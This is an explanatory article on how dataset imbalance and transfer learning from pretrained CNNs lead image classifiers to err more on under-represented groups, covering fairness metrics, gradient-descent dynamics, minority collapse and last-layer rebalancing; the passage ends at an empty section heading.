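# How dataset imbalance becomes biased model behaviour, and what transfer learning on pretrained CNNs shows

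## Imbalance, bias and transfer learning in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. These collections of pictures are seldom balanced. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) mentions that standard datasets may lack diversity in geography, gender and skin type. A group is a subset of the data that shares an attribute of this kind. It is under-represented when it has a small share of the training images, and classifiers often make more errors on such groups.

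Those errors are hard to trace to their source because many developers start from a network that someone else trained on a different, much larger dataset. A group may be rare in the larger dataset, in the developer's own, or in both. It is unclear how much rarity in the larger dataset still raises a group's error rate after the developer adapts the network to a new task.

### What a convolutional network computes

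A convolutional neural network (CNN) treats an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) describes how the network processes this grid. The network uses many small arrays of adjustable numbers, called kernels, typically three by three. At each position in the image, it multiplies a kernel's nine numbers by the nine values underneath and adds the products. The results form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the kernel. One kernel may respond to horizontal edges and another to vertical ones. The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two patch. The next layer applies its own kernels to the result, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated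 patterns.

This process turns the image into a list of numbers, called its features. DenseNet-121, a common CNN, computes 1,024 features per image. To make a prediction, the last layer calculates a score for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Two images with identical features therefore receive identical predictions, whatever the weights of the last layer.

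Training adjusts all the kernels and weights together. A loss function *L* measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and gradient descent moves each weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers *L*, replacing *w* with *w* − α·∂*L*/∂*w*, where α sets the step size. The loss is usually an average over the training images, so a group with 5% of the images supplies 5% of the terms.

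CNNs remain the standard tool in medical imaging, though they now compete with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute relations between all of them at once. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) found CNNs in 90.6% of 127 studies and transformers in 19.7%, with some studies using both. By June 2026, US regulators had authorised AI-enabled medical devices 1,614 times, 76.2% of them under the radiology panel, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. That count covers models of every design. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) compared six networks on brain scans. Their performance was statistically indistinguishable on data from the collection that had supplied the training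 images, but a transformer did best on scans from elsewhere.

### Pretraining and the two forms of transfer

A CNN has millions of adjustable weights, but a hospital may have only a few hundred labelled images to train it on. Training from scratch, which means starting from random weights and using only those images, tends to produce a network that fits its training images but does poorly on new ones. Developers usually get around this shortage with transfer learning. They start with a source model, a network already trained on a large dataset (pretraining), and train it further on data from a new problem, the target task (fine-tuning). A common choice for pretraining is ImageNet, which Yamashita and colleagues put at 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes. Transfer learning rests on the assumption that features useful for telling apart dogs, boats and furniture will also be useful for quite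 different pictures.

Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In fixed-feature transfer, the developer replaces the source model's last layer and trains only the new layer on the target data, keeping every other weight frozen. In full fine-tuning, the developer also replaces the last layer but trains every weight, so pretraining supplies only the starting point. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, since a developer can also freeze some layers and train the rest. Radiology researchers sometimes freeze the early layers because their edge detectors suit almost any image.

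The choice between fixed features and full fine-tuning can greatly affect accuracy. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, report that standard ImageNet networks reached 38.5% accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types with fixed features and 86.2% with full fine-tuning. On a dataset of flowers, the figures were much closer, at 91.8% and 97.1%. Full fine-tuning is usually more accurate, and *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that its advantage is clearest when the target dataset is large or unlike the pretraining data. Fixed features are still used because they need less computation. For example, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 133 disease classifiers on the frozen features of 13 public networks.

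If the source model gives two kinds of image nearly the same features, fixed-feature transfer can do little to separate them, because the new last layer receives only those features as input. Full fine-tuning can change the features, but only experiments can show whether it changes them enough to reduce bias against a rare group.

### Four meanings of imbalance

Researchers use "imbalance" for several conditions with different causes and remedies. For example, a dataset of chest X-rays might have two classes, disease and no disease, and two groups of patients, A and B. The counts below are invented to show each condition separately.

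| Condition | A, disease | A, no disease | B, disease | B, no disease | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unequal classes | 500 | 4,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Unequal groups within each class | 4,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Group correlated with the label | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Scarcity in absolute numbers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

When the classes are unequal, disease is rare in both groups, and a network that always predicts "no disease" is right 90% of the time. When the groups are unequal, the classes are balanced but group B makes up only a tenth of the images in each, so counting labels doesn't reveal the imbalance. The rare group need not be demographic or even recorded. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) gives scanner type, viewpoint and image resolution as examples of hidden minorities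 inside balanced classes.

When the group correlates with the label, the totals are still even, at 5,000 images per class and 5,000 per group. Yet a network can reach 90% accuracy on these data by recognising which group a patient belongs to, without looking for disease. An association like this, which holds in the training data but may not hold in use, is called a spurious correlation. In the scarcity row, every ratio is ideal, but 25 images per cell may still be too few to learn from.

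Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' rule to show where some of these conditions enter a prediction. They divide an image *x* into core content *c*, which determines the label, and an attribute *a*, such as the patient's group. The probability of a label *y* is then

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*c* | *y*) / P(*c*) × P(*a* | *y*, *c*) / P(*a* | *c*) × P(*y*).

Unequal classes act through the last factor, P(*y*), which raises the probability of the common class. A group correlated with the label acts through the middle factor, which exceeds one whenever the attribute is more frequent under a given label than expected from the core content alone. If groups are unequal in size but the attribute adds nothing about the label once the core content is known, the middle factor equals one however rare the group is. An ideal predictor using the true probabilities would make no additional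 errors on B merely because B is rare, so any harm from rarity must come from how a real network learns from a finite dataset.

A group's share of a dataset is also easy to confuse with its number of images. If a dataset has *n* images and a group's share is α, the group has α*n* images, so doubling the dataset at constant shares doubles the group's count but leaves the group just as under-represented. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) states that even a very lopsided ratio does little damage when the classes are well separated and each has enough examples.

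Real datasets mix these conditions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Yang and colleagues classify it as having unequal classes, unequal groups and a spurious correlation. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and when the task is to recognise blond hair, its smallest group is 1,387 blond men. The smallest group makes up a similar share of each training set, 1.2% in Waterbirds and 0.9% in CelebA, but CelebA's has about 25 times as many images. A method that works on one of these datasets may fail on the other because of that difference alone.

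### Measuring unequal errors

Suppose a classifier has a 2% error rate on a group that makes up 95% of test images and a 30% error rate on a group that makes up the other 5%. Its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. Someone who sees only this average would think the classifier is good and couldn't tell that it does badly on the smaller group. Rolf and colleagues give the general rule that the error over a population is the sum of each group's error multiplied by that group's share of the population.

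By the same arithmetic, the average gives developers only a weak incentive to reduce the smaller group's error. Cutting the larger group's error from 2% to 1% improves the average by 0.95 percentage points. To get the same improvement from the smaller group, a developer would have to cut its error from 30% to 11%. The average also depends on each group's share of the test set. With equal numbers from both groups, the same classifier would have an average error of 16%.

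Researchers therefore measure performance separately for each group. The accuracy gap is the absolute difference between two groups' accuracies, here 28 percentage points (98% minus 70%). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 70%. Sagawa and colleagues define groups by combining the label with the attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups (each type of bird on each background). A network with 97.3% average accuracy on this dataset had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

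Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which is seldom satisfactory in medicine. Sensitivity is the proportion of images with the disease that the classifier correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of images without the disease that it wrongly flags. Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier reports disease. The false positive rate difference is the difference in false positive rate between groups.

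The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Two groups can have equal AUCs but very different error rates. For example, group A's diseased images might score 0.6 and 0.8 and its healthy ones 0.2 and 0.4, while the corresponding scores in group B are each 0.2 higher. Both groups have an AUC of 1, but at a shared threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags no healthy patients in A and half of those in B. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that closing a gap in AUC requires a better model, whereas a developer can change a gap that arises at the threshold without retraining.

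The measured difference between the best and worst groups will be above zero even when a classifier serves all groups equally well, because each group's figure is estimated from a limited number of patients. If a group has 50 test images, one extra error lowers its accuracy by two percentage points. Researchers are therefore least likely to get a precise figure for small groups, the ones for which they most want it.

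These measures all compare errors, but "bias" has a second common meaning. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) found the two meanings persistently confused across 415 papers. The first is uneven performance across groups, and the paper suggests that too little training data from the rare group is a likely cause. The second is dependence of the predictions on an attribute, which the paper traces to a correlation between that attribute and the label. A classifier can have one kind of bias without the other, so a study that tests for one has not necessarily tested for both. For example, a flawless classifier makes no errors in any group, but if a disease is more common in one group, its positive predictions will be more common there too, and it is biased by the second definition.

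### From pretraining data to errors

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, ask whether a pretrained network's biases persist after fine-tuning, even on a carefully curated dataset. They call this persistence "bias transfer". In their opening example, a researcher who wants to classify animals removes the spurious correlations from a small dataset and makes sure that every relevant group has enough images. The dataset is too small for training from scratch, so the researcher downloads a pretrained network and fine-tunes it. Bias transfer covers any bias of the source model, including a reliance on texture or on an object's position, so evidence of it is not automatically evidence about under-represented groups.

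For under-representation, the hypothesis is a chain of causes:

pretraining composition → learned features → fine-tuned model → errors by group

Imbalance in the pretraining data may not bias the fine-tuned model. The network may still learn good features for a rare group, either because the group has enough images in absolute terms or because features learned from other groups work just as well for it. If it learns poor features, full fine-tuning may repair them. Any deficiency that remains may not matter if the target task does not use those features.

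Unequal errors in a fine-tuned model do not prove that the problem began with pretraining. The target data may themselves be imbalanced, or one group's images may be blurrier or its labels less reliable. Two public source models usually differ in much more than their share of any one group, so a difference in their results could have several explanations. The cleanest test would pretrain the same network twice, changing only the proportion of the data that comes from one group, then fine-tune both copies on identical target data and compare errors by group. However, if the total number of pretraining images stays constant, cutting a group's share also cuts its absolute count. Separating the effects of under-representation and scarcity therefore requires further runs that also vary the size of the dataset.

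## Theory of why gradient descent learns the majority first

The training loss is an average over images, so it splits into a part for each group. If *n*₁ of a dataset's *n* images belong to a majority and *n*₀ to a minority, then

*L* = *L*₁ + *L*₀ = (*n*₁/*n*) × (average loss on the majority) + (*n*₀/*n*) × (average loss on the minority).

The gradient of the loss is a vector made up of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. Because the loss is a sum over the data, its gradient is also a sum, *g*₁ + *g*₀, with one term from each group. The length of each term is the group's share of the data multiplied by the length of its average gradient per image. A network with random weights is about equally wrong on both groups, so these average gradients start out similar in length. If the majority has 95% of the images and the minority has 5%, the majority's term is then about 19 times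 as long and has a correspondingly larger effect on the weights.

The majority's stronger pull hurts the minority when their gradients point in different directions. When the gradients point in similar directions, steps that reduce the majority's loss also reduce the minority's.

### When the minority's loss rises

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) split the loss by class and followed each class separately. They measured recall, the proportion of a class's images that the network labels correctly. In one experiment they trained a small CNN to tell 30,000 pictures of animals from 500 pictures of vehicles, an imbalance of 60 to 1, and computed every step from the whole training set. Almost immediately, recall on animals rose to 100% and recall on vehicles fell to zero, which they call the minority initial drop.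 The network needed about 2,200 steps to reach an average recall of 70% on a balanced test set.

The drop follows from the geometry of a single step. Gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by −η(*g*₀ + *g*₁). For a small step, the minority's loss changes by approximately

Δ*L*₀ ≈ −η *g*₀·(*g*₀ + *g*₁) = −η‖*g*₀‖² × (1 + cos(α)·*C*).

Here α is the angle between the two gradients, and *C* = ‖*g*₁‖/‖*g*₀‖ is the length of the other class's gradient divided by that of the class's own gradient. The minority's loss therefore falls only if 1 + cos(α)·*C* > 0.

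At *C* = 60, this requires cos(α) > −1/60, so the angle must stay below about 91 degrees. At 100 degrees the expression in brackets is about −9.4, so the minority's loss rises 9.4 times as fast as it would have fallen without the majority. For the majority, *C* is 1/60, so its loss falls at any angle, and at 100 degrees the minority slows that fall by only 0.3%. When the two gradients are the same length, *C* = 1 and both losses fall at any angle below 180 degrees.

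Francazi and colleagues also show that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the loss for every class, even when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Adding classes makes the condition harder to meet. With ten equally large classes, the other nine can combine to give *C* = 9 in the worst case, which lowers the limit to about 96 degrees. Classes can therefore compete to some extent even in balanced data.

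The ratio of gradient lengths matters more than the ratio of image counts. The two ratios are close at the start of training, but as the network fits the majority, the majority's gradient shrinks and so does *C*. Only then can the minority's loss start to fall steadily. Francazi and colleagues expect the time needed to learn the minority to grow in proportion to the imbalance. They also point out that a difficult class can have large gradients without having many images. Weighting classes according to their image counts, a common remedy, therefore corrects the competition between classes at the start of training but not necessarily later.

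### Equalising the gradients

Per-class normalisation removes the difference in length by dividing each class's gradient by its own length before adding them, so the step becomes −η(*g*₀/‖*g*₀‖ + *g*₁/‖*g*₁‖). With small enough steps, both losses then fall if 1 + cos(α) > 0, which is true unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This condition doesn't depend on how rare the minority is. On the animals and vehicles, normalisation reduced the number of steps needed to reach 70% average recall from about 2,200 to 122, and raised the best test recall from 73.3% to 87.6%.

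Those runs used the whole training set for every step, which is too slow for most purposes. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of images. Francazi and colleagues found that per-class normalisation no longer prevented the initial drop when they used small batches. This happens because each image's gradient reflects that image's peculiarities as well as its class. Averaging over many images cancels most of the peculiarities, but a batch with 600 animals has only about 10 vehicles to average over. Normalisation corrects the length of the vehicles' gradient, but its direction remains partly random. The fraction of each unit-length gradient lost to this noise is inversely proportional to the number of images from the class in the batch, so if the images of both classes vary equally, the vehicles lose a fraction 60 times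 as large as the animals do.

Oversampling solves this problem by putting equal numbers of images from each class in every batch, repeating minority images as needed. The results for the animals and vehicles, with small batches, were as follows.

| Training method | Steps to 70% average test recall | Best average test recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary SGD | 1,540 | 81.0% |
| Oversampling | 11 | 89.3% |
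| Oversampling with per-class normalisation | 5 | 94.2% |

Adding normalisation to oversampling did not help everywhere. On a dataset with 100 classes, oversampling alone did slightly better, at 39.2% against 38.0%.

### Learning the label frequencies first

The condition on the angle explains why the minority's loss can rise, but not what the network learns in the meantime. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that it first learns how common each label is. If a network had to give the same output for every image, the output that minimises squared error would be the average label. For a dataset in which 95% of patients are healthy, that is 0.95 for "no disease" and 0.05 for "disease". A network at this stage classifies everyone as healthy, so its recall on the minority class is zero.

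The paper proves this for linear networks, which multiply and add but leave out the step that sets negative values to zero. These networks are too simple for practical image recognition, but their training has an exact solution. In that solution, the network learns separate associations, each between a pattern in the inputs and a pattern in the labels, and it learns the strongest ones fastest. Many networks also contain "bias terms", adjustable numbers that a layer adds regardless of the input (the name has nothing to do with unequal errors). A bias term acts like an extra input that is always switched on. Since every training example shares this input, its association with the average label is the strongest, so the network learns it first.

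The proof assumes that every example has the same total similarity to the rest of the dataset, which is only approximately true of real photographs. Rubruck and colleagues therefore also trained CNNs on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and CelebA. The outputs of these networks also moved towards the average label early in training. This happened even without bias terms, because ordinary images have a lot in common. When the researchers placed each digit class in its own part of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped, the early phase disappeared. Their comparison between linear networks and CNNs is qualitative, so it supports the order of learning but does not predict how long the phase lasts in a large network.

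A second linear model shows how a class's share sets the speed at which a network learns it. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, assume that the images of each class scatter randomly around a typical image, and that the typical images of different classes have nothing in common. If *p* is a class's share and σ² the amount of scatter, the strength of what the network has learned about that class after *t* steps is approximately

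*p*/(*p* + σ²) × (1 − e^(−η(*p* + σ²)*t*)),

with the typical images scaled to length one. The exponent contains *p*, so larger classes approach their final value sooner. In the example that the paper plots, the classes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, with σ² = 0.125 and η = 0.01. By the formula, they reach 90% of their final strength after about 370, 540 and 710 steps.

This order depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Vasudeva and colleagues compare ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, which separates the gradient of a layer's weights into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. In their model, spectral gradient descent learns all classes at the same speed, but both methods eventually reach the same weights, so its advantage is temporary. They also tested Muon, a practical optimiser built on the same idea, by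 training ResNet-18 (a CNN with 18 layers) on photographs with a class imbalance of 20 to 1. Muon did better on the minority classes than the two optimisers they compared it with, especially early in training, and about as well on the majority classes.

### Networks fitted to the majority alone

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) ask how far the weights of a network that ignores the minority (a "stereotypical predictor") are from those of a network that takes everyone into account (a "representative predictor"). They use the same split of the loss, but their minority can be any subset of the data, not only a class. The gradient of the majority's loss *L*₁ is zero at the stereotypical predictor's weights, and the gradient of the full loss *L* is zero at the representative predictor's weights.

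Under strong imbalance, each stereotypical predictor provably has a representative counterpart whose weights are at most 4τ/δ away. Here τ is an upper limit on both the length of the minority's gradient and how quickly that gradient changes as the weights move, and δ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's loss near its stereotypical predictors. At a stereotypical predictor, the majority's gradient is zero, so only the minority's gradient, with length at most τ, moves the weights. As the weights move away, the majority's opposing gradient grows by roughly δ or more per unit of distance. The two gradients balance at a distance of at most about τ/δ, and the factor of 4 allows for changes in curvature along the way. Since *L*₀ contains the minority's share of the data, halving that share while keeping the same kinds of images roughly halves the bound.

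Two predictors with similar weights can still treat the minority differently, and the representative predictor can still treat it badly. Bachoc and colleagues give an example with a single weight, in which the majority's loss is *L*₁ = *w*²/2 and the minority's is *L*₀ = ε(*w* − 1)²/2. The majority's best value is 0, the minority's is 1, and the full loss is lowest at ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, that is about 0.0099, and the minority's loss is still 98% of what it was at the majority's best value. More training cannot help here because one weight cannot suit both groups. A large network has many weights, so a small change to them may correct the minority's predictions without disturbing the majority's.

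Gradient descent can take a long time to move from a stereotypical predictor to the representative one, even when they are close. The bound implies that, outside small regions around the stereotypical predictors, every step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. Inside these regions the gradient is small, so the weights move slowly. If Λ is the largest curvature of the full loss, the gradient at distance *r* from the representative predictor is at most Λ*r*. Reducing this distance to a fraction *q* of its starting value therefore takes at least (1/Λ) × ln(1/*q*) units of training time. In the single-weight example, reducing the distance by 90% takes about 230 steps of size 0.01.

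That lower limit does not include the minority's share of the data, and a similar limit applies to the final approach to any minimum, including one for balanced data. It also describes what Bachoc and colleagues call an "unlucky" path, which passes directly through a stereotypical predictor. The theory shows that such a path is possible, but only experiments can measure how much extra training a minority usually needs.

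Their main test used ResNet-18 to distinguish cars from trucks, with cars making up about 3% of the images. They first trained the network on the trucks alone and then continued with the full dataset. Over 30 runs, the network took an average of 469 epochs (passes through the training data) to settle at the representative predictor. By then its weight vector had moved by only about 0.6% of its length. This starting point is extreme because the first stage of training included no images labelled "car".

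The delay is much smaller in a less artificial comparison on the same data. Starting from random weights, the network reached 99% accuracy overall after 100 epochs and 99% on cars after 140, or 40% more training. Starting from a stereotypical predictor, it needed 600 epochs to reach 99% on cars. Training was therefore much slower from the biased starting point than from a random one, although both stages of training used the same task, unlike in transfer learning.

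Bachoc and colleagues also measured the delay on ten classes of photographs after cutting one class to 50 images and leaving 5,000 in each of the others. Across seven CNNs, the rare class took 145% to 450% longer than the dataset as a whole to reach 90% training accuracy. At 99% accuracy the delay was only 34% to 70%, so its size depends heavily on the threshold. When they switched to AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the delay at the 90% threshold was still 220% to 465% in the five CNNs they tried.

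The bound may not apply to networks like these. It requires δ to be above zero, but networks with more weights than training images usually have directions in which the loss hardly changes. Bachoc and colleagues defend the assumption partly by citing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that adds curvature in every direction, but their main image experiments didn't use it. The measured delays are therefore better evidence about CNNs than the formula 4τ/δ is.

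### Rare groups compared with rare classes

Most of these results concern rare classes, but in the earlier example of unequal groups, group B made up a tenth of the chest X-rays and had the same mix of labels as group A. A network that has learned only the label frequencies does equally badly on both groups. The two groups' gradients may also point in similar directions, because the network must recognise the same disease in both. With *C* = 9 and an angle of 60 degrees, 1 + cos(α)·*C* equals 5.5, so group B's loss falls 5.5 times as fast as it would from B's own gradient alone. The theory predicts a conflict only if reducing the loss on each group requires different changes to the weights, for instance because the disease looks different in B.

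A correlation between group and label can create such a conflict. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits in which the colour matched the label 99% of the time. The networks quickly learned to classify digits in the usual colour almost perfectly. They improved much more slowly on digits in the opposite colour when trained with the two conventional optimisers, but with Muon they improved on both kinds early in training. Bachoc and colleagues found a milder delay in satellite photographs of highways and rivers. About 3% of the images were bluish, and the network needed 45% more training to reach 90% accuracy on them. Rivers may well be bluish more often than highways, so this delay could come from a correlation with the label as well as from rarity.

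The classifier need not favour the majority throughout training either. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and Baratin (2024) derive an exact description of SGD for a linear classifier trained on several sub-populations. Different properties of the sub-populations affect the classifier at different times, so the group it favours can change during training. The groups' shares of the data alone are therefore not enough to predict which group has the higher error when training stops.

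### From delay to lasting bias

A delay becomes a lasting bias if training stops before the minority has caught up. In the comparison of cars and trucks, a developer who stopped at 99% overall accuracy would have stopped 40 epochs too early for the cars. Developers cannot check for this unless they have recorded which group each example belongs to.

Training for longer does not always solve the problem. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained small networks on 30 imbalanced datasets of tables rather than images. In most of them, training accuracy on the minority class fell to zero and later rose to 100%, but accuracy on new minority examples generally remained well below accuracy on the majority. The networks had memorised the minority examples without learning a rule that worked on others. Bachoc and colleagues found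 a similar pattern in a model made of decision trees, trained on census data to predict income. With more training, its accuracy on high-income women rose from 55% to 85% on the training data but levelled off at 60% on the test data, up from 53%.

Imbalance did little harm on some of the datasets that Mustapha and colleagues used. One had an imbalance of 110 to 1 but well-separated classes, and the network learned both classes equally fast and did well on new examples. Another had an imbalance of 111 to 1 but more than 1,290 minority examples. The network learned the minority more slowly than the majority there, but its accuracy on the minority did not collapse at the start. It did collapse on a dataset with a ratio of 36 to 1 and only seven minority examples. A network might generalise badly from seven examples even with no majority present, so these results do not separate the effect of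 imbalance from the effect of having few examples.

The experiment with animals and vehicles better separates the effect of scarcity from the effect of how SGD handles imbalance, because every method had the same 500 photographs of vehicles. Oversampling raised the best average test recall from 81.0% to 89.3%, and ordinary SGD did not close the gap in 80,000 steps. Scarcity cannot explain that gap, so some of the lost accuracy came from how SGD handled the imbalance. Francazi and colleagues suggest one possible reason. Full-batch gradient descent stops when the two class gradients cancel, with *g*₀ = −*g*₁. If they are not both zero, the average vehicle must have a gradient 60 times as long as the average animal's, which typically means that the vehicles still have much larger errors. The recall figures do not show whether oversampling improved the features or only how the last layer used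 them.

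## Theory of how imbalance shapes features and why fine-tuning can leave them in place

Imbalance can harm a network in two places. The last layer may give good features the wrong weights, or the earlier layers may compute features that describe a rare class or group badly. In transfer learning, fine-tuning usually starts by discarding the source model's last layer. This removes any harm confined to that layer, but the new model still starts with any poor features from the earlier layers.

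### Rare classes that merge

The last layer has one weight vector per class. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied where these vectors end up after long training. To make the mathematics manageable, they treated the features of each training image as free variables, constrained only by a limit on their average squared length. A second limit applies to the weight vectors, and both limits stand in for weight decay.

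With balanced classes, the best solution is symmetrical. All images of a class have the same features, and the class's weight vector points in their direction. The cosine between the weight vectors of any two of the *K* classes is −1/(*K* − 1). For ten classes, that is an angle of about 96 degrees, the largest angle that can separate every pair of ten vectors.

Now suppose that some classes have *R* times as many images as the others. As *R* grows, the majority classes dominate the loss, and telling the minority classes apart reduces it very little, so the minority classes' weight vectors move closer together. Above some value of *R* they coincide, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. For any given image, the network then gives all the minority classes equal probability. The proof covers only the limit as *R* tends to infinity. The evidence for collapse at a finite ratio comes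 from numerical solutions of the simplified model and experiments with real CNNs.

In the simplified model, the features of the rare classes must merge too. If two classes of the same size share a weight vector, they always get the same score, so the features that minimise the loss for one also minimise it for the other. A new last layer could not separate the merged classes. In a real network, the features depend on the images, so they need not merge so completely.

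Total collapse can require extreme imbalance. With seven majority classes and three minority classes, ResNet-18 reached it at a ratio of 3,000 on small pictures of clothing, with two images in each minority class, and at 5,000 on small photographs of objects, with one image in each. Stronger weight decay caused collapse at lower ratios.

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues separated the effect of imbalance from that of scarcity by giving each rare class five or six images and varying only the size of the majority classes. Accuracy on the rare classes was higher when all classes were equally small than when the majority classes were 1,000 times larger. Oversampling recovered some of the lost accuracy, but unevenly. On the clothing pictures, it raised accuracy on the rare classes from 15.3% to 41.1% in a VGG network (an older CNN design) with three majority classes, but only from 5.5%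 to 8.1% in a ResNet-18 with seven majority classes.

Minority collapse needs at least two rare classes, because the weight vector of a single rare class has no other rare-class vector to merge with. It also does not apply directly to a rare group within a class, such as group B in the chest X-ray example, because the last layer has no separate weight vector for that group.

### Rebalancing only the last layer

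If the features of rare classes are still usable, a better last layer should recover much of the lost accuracy. Kang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019). They used ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of ImageNet, with a few large classes and many small ones. Its 1,000 classes range from 1,280 images down to five. They trained a 50-layer CNN on this imbalanced data, froze its features, and trained a new last layer for 10 epochs on batches that drew equally from all classes. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, with classes grouped by their number of training images.

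| Training method | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Balanced batches from the start | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary training, then a new last layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary training, then retraining of all layers | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

Retraining only the last layer more than tripled accuracy on the rarest classes and worked better than retraining the whole network. This procedure is called decoupled training because it trains the features and the last layer separately.

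Part of the problem was that classes with more images tended to have longer weight vectors. A class's score is the length of its weight vector, times the length of the image's features, times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a common class has a weight vector of length 2, a rare class has one of length 0.5, and the features have length 1. If the cosines are 0.5 for the common class and 0.9 for the rare one, the scores are 1.0 and 0.45. The network predicts the common class even though the features are more closely aligned with the rare class's vector. Dividing each weight vector by its length changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.9, so the network predicts the rare class. Kang and colleagues used a milder version of this correction, dividing by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1, and reached 49.4% overall without retraining anything.

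They concluded that imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning good features. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) likewise reports that ordinary random sampling is the best way to learn features in decoupled training. However, this finding comes from comparing ways of sampling the same imbalanced data. Repeating rare images did not produce better features, but a balanced dataset of the same size might have. Even with the new last layer, accuracy was 34.5 percentage points lower on the rarest classes than on the most common ones. Poorer features could explain that gap, but so could the difficulty of fitting a last layer to fewer than 20 examples per class.

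Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 152-layer CNN, pretrained on the full, roughly balanced ImageNet, on a long-tailed dataset of 365 types of scene. Accuracy on the rarest scenes was 8.2%, and rescaling the last layer's weight vectors raised it to 31.8%. Balanced pretraining therefore did not protect the network from imbalance in the target data, and much of the resulting error came from the last layer.

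### Signs of weaker features

In *InsideBias*, Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) looked for the effect of imbalance inside the network. They trained two small CNNs to classify faces as male or female, using 18,000 images from three broad ancestry groups. In the biased versions, one group supplied 90% of the images and the others 5% each, while in the balanced version each group supplied a third.

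The researchers measured how strongly the last convolutional layer responded to each group. They averaged each feature map over all positions in the image, took the highest average in the layer, and divided the weakest group's result by the strongest group's. A ratio of 1 means equal responses. The VGG network had ratios of 0.69 to 0.83 after biased training and 0.93 after balanced training. The ResNet had ratios of 0.85 to 0.90 after biased training and 0.99 after balanced training. The largest accuracy gap between groups was 4.3 percentage points after biased training and less than one point after balanced training.

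These ratios come from only 15 face images and one trained network per condition. They also don't follow group shares exactly. In the VGG network trained mostly on faces of East Asian ancestry, the response was nearly the same for that group (2.90) as for one of the groups with a 5% share (2.89). Reducing a group to 5% also cut its images from 6,000 to 900, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a small share from the effect of having few images. A weaker response doesn't necessarily contain less information, since a later layer can multiply it by a larger weight. The networks classified all 15 images correctly with very high confidence, despite the differences in response.

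A network may also rely on fewer features to recognize rare classes. It can fit a narrow range of training examples with a handful of strong features, but it needs a broader set to fit the more varied examples of a common class. If a new image of the rare class lacks one of those strong features, the network may give a common class a higher score.

Features can produce unequal errors without class imbalance. Cui, Zhu and colleagues, in *Classes Are Not Equal*, trained ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, which is roughly balanced, and found class accuracies ranging from 100% for ostriches to 16% for screens. The classes' weight vectors already had similar lengths, so the correction that helped on ImageNet-LT had little to correct.

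Cui and colleagues then removed the influence of the learned last layer in two ways. They classified each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features, and they trained networks with a fixed last layer whose weight vectors had equal lengths and equal angles between them. Large differences between classes remained in both tests, which suggests that the features caused them. The difficult classes had more varied features and overlapped more with other classes. Class size cannot explain these differences, since the classes had similar numbers of images. A class in a balanced dataset can still contain rare groups, but Cui and colleagues compared only whole classes.

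### Pretraining with and without labels

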